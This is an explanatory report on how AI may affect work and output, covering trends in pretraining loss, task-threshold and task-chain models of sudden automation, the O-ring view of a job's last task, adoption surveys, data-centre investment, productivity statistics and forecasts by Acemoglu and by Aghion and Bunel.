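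The growing use of agents also makes Tadepalli's method harder to apply to new data. It measures growth in research effort by the growth of human staff, which is reasonable while AI does little of the work. Once agents do much of it, research effort grows faster than staff, and ignoring this would overstate the returns.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that this loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

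A strong feedback loop could produce such a change, but so could a delay followed by a burst of human work. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in about March 2026 and could use two years of accumulated research and much more computing power at once. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is correct, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a self-sustaining feedback loop would keep it going.

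Another reason the new trend is weak evidence on efficiency is that the models were not all trained with the same amount of computing power. A larger training run lowers loss even if the algorithms stay the same. Without knowing how much computing power went into each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement would have been possible with a fixed stock of chips. The efficiency condition also depends on how much computing power a model needs to run, and loss is a poor guide to that.

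Loss is also only loosely connected to capability. Kaplan points out that it doesn't include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

Two broader indices of capability do not show the break in trend seen in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until someone explains the mismatch, the sevenfold change in loss is not evidence that AI is taking over research tasks seven times as fast.

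Even an acceleration in capability needn't come from AI doing research. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were still poor, and that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company had a single jump, which may simply reflect when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This fits nostalgebraist's explanation, although AI assistance could still have contributed to the later jump at Anthropic.

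## Why steady technical progress can displace work suddenly

Even if AI's capabilities rise at a constant pace, people can lose work suddenly, because AI may become able to do many tasks at almost the same time, or to do the one remaining task that kept a person in a job.

### When thresholds lie close together

Each task has a threshold, the level of capability at which AI can do it. Steady progress automates tasks steadily only if their thresholds are well spread out.

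Suppose AI's capability rises by one point a year, and an office has 100 tasks whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 10 points. About two thirds of the thresholds lie within four points of the average if the spread is wide, and within one point if it is narrow.

| Year | Tasks AI can do, wide spread | Tasks AI can do, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 0 |
| 8 | 31 | 2 |
| 9 | 40 | 16 |
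| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 60 | 84 |
| 12 | 69 | 98 |
| 15 | 89 | 100 |

AI never gains more than ten tasks in a year with the wide spread, but with the narrow one it gains 34 in each of the two busiest years, after eight years of gaining almost none. The staff would have had little warning in year 8, although AI was improving just as fast then as later.

A single missing skill can cause a jump in automation even when the thresholds are widely spread. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks also require reading handwriting, which AI can't do until year 12. By then AI is otherwise good enough for about 21 of those 30 tasks, so all 21 become automatable at once. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in computing power is a guess at how widely such thresholds are spread across all cognitive work.

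### Crashing waves and rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and their MIT-based team (2026) looked for sudden jumps of this kind in ordinary work. They started from O*NET's list of occupational tasks and kept those in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They used GPT-5 to write short, realistic examples of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them.

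The results cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Raters thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits. They judged about 50% to be at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% to be better.

AI did only slightly worse on longer tasks, with its success rate falling from 60% to about 53% when a task took a person ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also analysed METR's data on software and research tasks, where their estimate implies a fall from 60% to about 34%. They compare their own flatter relationship between task length and success to a rising tide, and a steep one like METR's to a crashing wave, because a modest improvement then takes AI from usually failing to usually succeeding at tasks of a certain length.

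AI models improved quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The gains were about the same at every task length and in nearly every group of occupations. At this pace, the success rate on a typical task takes about six years to rise from 25% to 75%. Even in the "wave" scenario, with the steeper slope and METR's 131-day doubling time, the same rise takes about two and a half years.

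The contrast between the two curves is somewhat uncertain. METR (2026) cautions that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so its estimates for 20% and 80% success partly depend on the one for 50%. The tasks also differ. Many of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have a clearly right answer, while many of the MIT tasks have a range of acceptable answers.

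The MIT study has several other limits:

- It covers only work that AI can deliver as text, in answers of up to 700 words.
- The prompt supplied all the necessary information, which at work may be scattered across files or in a colleague's head.
- The main success rate requires only minimally sufficient quality.
- No model in the study is from 2026.

In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens as warning that the success rates don't show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today. If the trend continues, most of these tasks will reach success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this projection an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to become harder to sustain.

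Steady improvement in AI capabilities could still lead to sudden automation. Suppose employers hand a task to AI only once AI succeeds at it 90% of the time. In the study's projections, AI's average success rate starts at 67% on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. At the measured pace of improvement, five-day tasks reach 90% about two and a half years after six-minute tasks. Employers would automate little for years, and then tasks of almost every length would reach the threshold in quick succession. In practice, automation would be more gradual, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Employers also require different success rates, so a hospital, for example, would wait longer than a marketing agency.

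### Automating several tasks in a row

The thresholds of neighbouring tasks also depend on one another. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a worker who gives a task to AI writes the request, checks the result and tries again if it is wrong. If AI does several consecutive tasks, the worker checks only the final result. Adding a task to the chain therefore saves a check, but makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

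In one of their examples, three tasks take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the last one takes 4 minutes. If the firm considers each task separately, a person does the first two and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 minutes of the worker's time. If AI does all three, the chain succeeds only about one time in four, but the worker spends only 15.6 minutes checking, even with the repeated attempts. The firm therefore saves time by giving AI the middle task as well, even though AI fails at that task 70% of the time.

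Chains also make the benefits of better AI uneven. In another example, an easy task takes a person 8 minutes and a hard one takes 6. For AI, the hard task is like getting eleven easy ones right in a row.

| AI's success rate on the easy task | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Person does both tasks | 14.0 |
| 70% | AI does the easy task | 11.7 |
| 90% | AI does the easy task | 10.4 |
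| 95% | AI does both tasks | 7.4 |
| 100% | AI does both tasks | 4.0 |

The firm hands over the hard task when the success rate passes about 92%. One more percentage point of success saves the worker about three seconds just below that threshold and over a minute just above it.

As with the laundry's ironing machine, the switch saves nothing, but it changes the work at once. The six minutes once spent doing the hard task by hand are now spent requesting the result and checking it, so someone whose job was to do that task loses that job, even though the firm needs as many hours of labour as before.

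In the model, each run of the AI costs the firm nothing extra, so only the worker's time counts, and checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last task. The second assumption is doubtful for long chains, since a mistake in the original data can be hard to spot in a finished report. Demirer and colleagues argue that chains would still save time even if each extra task added a little checking time.

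They also looked for chains in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Tasks done with AI tend to be next to each other, and a task is about five percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the one before or after it is. But the average run of such tasks is only 1.45 tasks long, so most of the sudden changes that long chains could cause have yet to happen. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it. In a second dataset, where business practitioners had recorded the order, the runs were also longer than chance would produce.

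Firms can eventually redraw the boundaries between jobs as well. Gans (2026) finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that smooth technical change usually shifts the content of jobs gradually. The change is abrupt when it alters the number of separate jobs, or when a standard way of passing on work makes it easy to split a job in two.

### The last task in a job

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is about production in which a mistake in any one task can spoil the result. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the version by Gans and Goldfarb, output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and workers divide their time among the tasks that machines don't do.

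Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If two hours give a quality of 1, output is 1. When a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three. The quality of those three rises to 1.33, and output rises to about 2.4. With two tasks automated, output is 4.

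The next table shows what happens if machines do three of the tasks and keep improving. The worker spends all eight hours on the remaining task and does it at a quality of 4.

| Quality of machines | Output if the worker does the last task | Output if machines do everything | Difference the worker makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 172 | 150 | 21 |
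| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker at first becomes much more valuable as the machines improve, because better work on the other three tasks multiplies the value of the fourth. The worker's contribution peaks when the machines reach a quality of 3 and falls to zero by the time they reach 4. Pay could follow the same path, rising for years and then collapsing. Gans writes in Agglomerations that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the firm has an alternative to the worker just as the worker's contribution is growing.

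Adoption can also be sudden. If each machine has a quality of 2 and costs 8 units of output, one machine raises output to 4.7, which doesn't cover its cost. Two machines raise it to 16 and cost 16, while three raise it to 32 and cost 24. A firm would therefore buy all three together, even though it would reject them if it tested them one at a time.

These results depend heavily on how much extra time improves the remaining work. A lawyer who spends four times as long on a contract probably won't make it four times as good. If extra time helps less, the worker gains less from partial automation, and a machine can match the worker on the last task sooner.

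Firms also gain more from automating a job's last task than any earlier one, because only the last one saves them the whole wage. Imas concludes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that jobs with few tasks are most at risk. A long-haul lorry driver mainly drives, so reliable self-driving lorries could eliminate the job. A management consultant does at least seven or eight tasks and may benefit when AI takes over some of them. A reader commented on the post that jobs with many tasks should then disappear abruptly, because firms will wait until only the last task is left to automate. Farms in corn country kept horses for a similar reason until tractors could weed between the rows.

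Employment can fall even if the remaining workers earn more. If each worker produces five times as much and customers buy only twice as much, the firm needs 60% fewer workers.

### Why counting exposed tasks misleads

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs use exposure indices, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. According to Imas, one widely cited study found that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. The economists who built that index said clearly that exposure doesn't mean job loss, but readers often assume it does.

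Adding up tasks assumes that automating one has no effect on the others. In the four-task example, a job with three automated tasks counts as 75% exposed, but the worker who does the fourth may be worth more than before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. For a job with a single essential task, such as driving, an index can understate the risk, because its score may stay low until shortly before the job disappears.

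The order of tasks also affects whether a firm uses AI. Demirer and colleagues describe a process with two tasks that suit AI and two that don't. An index that counts suitable tasks would give this process the same score in any order. But if the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable tasks are next to each other, AI does both, and the work takes about 24 minutes.

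Which tasks remain also matters. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that automating the simpler parts of a job raises the expertise it requires, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. Automating the expert parts lowers pay and opens the job to more people. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu), the outcome depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest of the job. Princeton's summary of this work gives radiology as a job whose tasks are hard to separate, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases.

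Demirer and colleagues find that people use AI for a larger share of the tasks in more exposed occupations. Once they account for exposure, the arrangement of tasks has no clear effect on AI use across O*NET occupations. But in business processes where practitioners recorded the order of the tasks, people use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered. An exposure index is therefore a reasonable guide to where people will use AI, but a poor guide to who will lose work and when.

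### Single occupations and total output

When machines take over an occupation's last task, the occupation can end without much effect on the economy. Suppose an occupation earns 1% of all income and machines take over all its work within a year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, unlimited output of that work would make the economy about 1% richer, or about 2% richer if the displaced workers were equally productive elsewhere.

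Switching to a chain also has little immediate effect on output, because the switch itself saves nothing. Firms differ in how well they use AI, so they switch at different times. Demirer and colleagues show that, under some additional assumptions, these differences can turn abrupt changes inside firms into a smooth relationship for the whole economy. This smoothing would be weaker if most firms relied on the same few models and one new release led many of them to switch at once.

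Total output could jump if thresholds were close together across much of the economy. In the office with the narrow spread, the share of tasks left to people falls from 50% to 16% between years 10 and 11. That is an automation rate, x, of 68%, about 40 times the American average since 1950. Output would jump only if firms adopted the AI that quickly and had enough computing power to run it. If only cognitive work were automated, the remaining tasks would also limit total output, as calculated earlier.

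Many occupations could also lose their last human task at the same time, if people were still needed in them only because AI lacked the same ability, such as working for weeks without supervision. AI research employs few people, but automating its last human task could affect many other occupations, because faster research would lead to earlier automation of other work.

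## What AI has automated so far, and its effect on output

Suppose an accountant earns $2,000 for a 40-hour week. AI could do 20 hours of this work (50%), the accountant uses it for two (5%), and the firm pays $5 a week for the subscription (about 0.25% of the total cost). People often confuse these three percentages when they make claims about how much AI has automated.

### What AI could do and where people use it

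Nobody has a good estimate of how much of all work AI could do in late 2026. In the MIT study in the last section, raters thought a manager would accept 60% of AI's answers, but the study covered only tasks whose results AI could deliver as text. Most tests of AI agents are about programming. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026, describes a study that compared 43 such tests with American occupations. Computer and mathematical jobs dominate the tests but make up 7.6% of employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the coverage, although 88% of its work is digital.

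Surveys give better figures for how many people and firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economist Jeffrey Allen, reports that 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder's summary of the report.

| Who uses AI | Share |
|---|---|
| All American firms | 18% |
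| Finance firms | about 30% |
| Professional services firms | about 33% |
| Workers in finance | 63% |
| Workers in professional services | 62% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, according to their executives | about 70% |

The last figure comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, which Imas also summarises. The figure is probably so much higher than 18% partly because most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. In a European survey, 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones used AI. In Anthropic's data, use of its AI is concentrated among white-collar workers with middle to high wages.

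Most of this use is light. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call adoption in American firms "widespread but shallow" in *AI, Productivity, and Work*.

If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours a week and worked 15% faster during that time, they would save about half a percent of their working hours. The 15% is roughly the gain that researchers measured among 5,172 customer-support workers. AI that works for long periods without supervision could raise these savings quickly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there were already working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

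### From revenue to a share of tasks

In 2023, Davidson used the size of the AI market as a rough guide to how much work AI could readily automate. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and workers received about half of it. Automating 1% of their work would therefore be worth about $0.5 trillion a year:

share of tasks = yearly value of AI's work / $50 trillion

The AI market was then worth between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, which corresponds to automating at most 0.2% of tasks. Davidson's takeoff starts at 20%, which would be worth $10 trillion a year.

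Spending on data centres gives a generous upper estimate of AI's share of tasks in 2026. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports projections that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together invest more than $800 billion this year. That is more than the cash they earn from all their operations, including advertising and online shopping. Much of the investment is a bet on future demand, so it is a poor measure of what customers pay for AI now. Even if customers did pay that much, AI's share of tasks would be only 1.6%.

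Revenue can understate how much work AI does, because AI is cheap. In the earlier insurance example, a language model processes a claim for 50 cents instead of $4. At that ratio, AI earning $100 billion in revenue would replace $800 billion of human work, or 1.6% of tasks instead of 0.2%. But some revenue comes from uses that replace no paid work, because people also use AI for things they would never have paid anyone to do. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, but the true share would still be far below 20%.

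Revenue also measures what customers have bought so far, whereas Davidson's 20% threshold refers to what AI could readily automate. Low revenue therefore doesn't show that AI is far from the threshold. Investors reacted sooner than Davidson assumed. In the Full Takeoff Model, investment speeds up once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and world spending on computing then doubles every three years. The five companies' total investment roughly doubled in one year, from 2025 to 2026.

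### How data centres affect GDP

So far, AI has raised American output mainly through data centre construction and a boom in share prices. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend.

Furman assumes that the United States imports about 75% of what the extra spending buys. When an American company buys a foreign chip, statisticians add the price to investment and subtract it again as an import, so GDP doesn't change. The remaining quarter comes to about 0.3% of GDP. Furman put the spending into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which also allows for higher interest rates, and found that GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without it. Shareholders also spend more when rising share prices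 make them feel richer, and including this effect doubles the gain to 0.6%.

A year earlier, Furman had calculated that without data centres and related technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). His calculation only removed some kinds of investment from the growth figures, so it couldn't show how fast the economy would have grown without the boom. Interest rates might otherwise have been lower, and companies might have built other things. The 2026 estimate is a better measure of the boom's effect, although it depends on one model. That effect is on the level of GDP and built up over more than two years, so it amounts to less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year.

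None of this measures automation, because a data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not anyone later uses its computers, and Furman's simulation deliberately leaves out any gain in productivity. If construction stopped and share prices lost their AI gains, the model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year, and would be a quarter of a point lower than otherwise in the year after.

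### The productivity statistics

American output per hour of work grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the whole year, so the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%. Growth in the year to the end of 2025 was 2.8%, so productivity growth slowed during 2026 while AI improved quickly.

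Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or work their staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes an estimate of TFP growth that removes both effects. That estimate was 0.07% for the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Adjusted TFP is volatile too, so one year near zero is weak evidence that AI has contributed nothing.

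Economists have not agreed on whether AI is raising productivity. In early 2026 Furman, until then a sceptic, accepted that AI might be adding to productivity, as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had argued. In November, Furman described the signs as "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

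Companies' own reports are also mixed. More than 80% of firms in the survey of 6,000 executives said that AI had not affected their productivity or employment in the past three years. Executives studied by Baslandze and colleagues did report gains, but the measured gains were smaller. Individual workers can also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment is a good reason to prefer measured output to self-reports.

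Gains may be small because firms first have to reorganise. They spend time on training and new procedures, which statisticians mostly don't count as investment, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting such investment in earlier computer technology would raise the level of American TFP by 15.9%. The J-curve may well apply to AI, but disappointing productivity figures don't show that it does, because they could also occur without a later boom.

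### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu published a well-known forecast in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel answered it the same year. Both forecasts use the task model's formula for the immediate gain from automation:

TFP gain = share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work and that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, so AI would affect about 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14%, total factor productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered this estimate to 0.53% because he expected later tasks to be harder for AI than the ones researchers had studied.

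Aghion and Bunel chose inputs from a wider range of studies and estimated TFP gains between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The median adds up to about 7% over ten years, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each one can produce a difference this large. For example, AI that affected 25% of work and saved 28% of its cost would raise TFP by 7%.

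Acemoglu's most doubtful input is the 23%, which comes from the computer-vision study by Svanberg and colleagues. Language models usually have lower fixed costs, so a larger share of language tasks is probably worth automating. The formula also leaves out later gains as machines keep improving at each task. Neither forecast made with this formula includes faster research.

The executives in the international survey expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5 percentage points a year. This is much closer to Aghion and Bunel's median. Brynjolfsson expects more. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes him saying that AI is creating the potential for "massive productivity gains".

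It isn't yet possible to tell from the statistics which forecast is right. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year is far too small to detect in figures that changed by 0.7 points between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Aghion and Bunel's median would become visible after several years. In early 2026, American output per hour was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. Three years of Aghion and Bunel's median gain would add up to about 2%, but the match is probably a coincidence if most of the rise began before generative AI.

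### The missing white-collar jobs

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

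The researchers say that employers have mostly hired fewer of these workers rather than laying them off. They caution that AI may not be the whole cause, because interest rates rose and companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. The timing supports this caution, since the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for AI to have replaced many people.

Other evidence points to some effect of AI on hiring. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of vacancies in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described few layoffs but less hiring. These companies chose to use AI, so they are not typical. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in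 their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole.

Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, that would be only about 1% of American jobs. By comparison, in Jones and Tonetti's series, machines take over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks in an ordinary year. The comparison is rough because AI may also have taken over tasks from people who kept their jobs and now do other tasks.

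### Slow acceleration or the start of a fast one?

Most of the models are consistent with fast progress in AI and small effects on output. If AI continues the pattern of American private business, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to rise by only about half a percentage point by 2075. In the earlier example, where the automated share f rises by one percentage point a year, growth eventually explodes, but it rises by only about one percentage point in the first 30 years.

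Growth also starts slowly in Davidson's faster model. In the median simulation, world output grows about 3.4% a year ten years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, and about 9% a year five years before. Today's growth would therefore fit AI reaching that point in the mid-2030s better than in 2031. This is only weak evidence against 2031, because the model leaves out delays in adoption.

A stable labour market doesn't rule out faster growth either. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, based on the work of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI roughly doubles the growth rate.

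The statistics count against the most extreme versions of these models. GATE's default planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 30 times what the five big companies are investing in 2026, and the model predicts 23% growth in 2027. Jones and Tonetti's version in which all machines improve as computers did starts with 4.2% growth in income per person. American output per hour is growing at half that rate, so if machines are going to improve that way, the effect on output has yet to begin.

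Three series would help to tell a slow acceleration from the early part of a fast one.

| Series | Slow acceleration | Early part of a fast one |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate, x | Stays near 1.7% a year | Rises year after year |
| Capital share | Stays roughly steady | Keeps rising as AI takes over tasks faster than it gets cheaper |
| Share of spending on tasks AI already does well | Falls as AI gets cheaper | Holds steady or rises |

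The automation rate is the most direct test, but Jones and Tonetti's series ends in 2023, when people did 19% of tasks. At that share, an x of 1.7% would move 0.3% of all tasks to machines in a year. An x of 7%, enough to add 10 points to growth when σ is 0.3, would move 1.3%. A single survey could easily miss this difference. After three years, the totals would be about 1% and 3.7%, a gap researchers might detect if they used the same list of tasks each time.

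The capital share is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Carollo and colleagues report that the data-centre boom has pushed up the price of memory chips, which can raise the income of chip makers' owners even if no more tasks are automated. Growth can also accelerate while the capital share stays constant, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues.

The third series would help estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI made translation ten times cheaper relative to everything else, spending on translation relative to other things would fall by about two thirds with a σ of 0.5 and roughly triple with a σ of 1.5. In the second case, the tasks that people still do would hold back growth much less. Computers' falling share of income suggests the first case, though growth could still be fast if x rose enough.

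Total spending on AI can't replace this series, because it rises whenever firms give AI new tasks, whatever the value of σ. Researchers would need to track spending on tasks that AI has already largely taken over. Nobody publishes spending by task, but many firms buy translation and customer support as separate services, so sales of those services could provide a first test.
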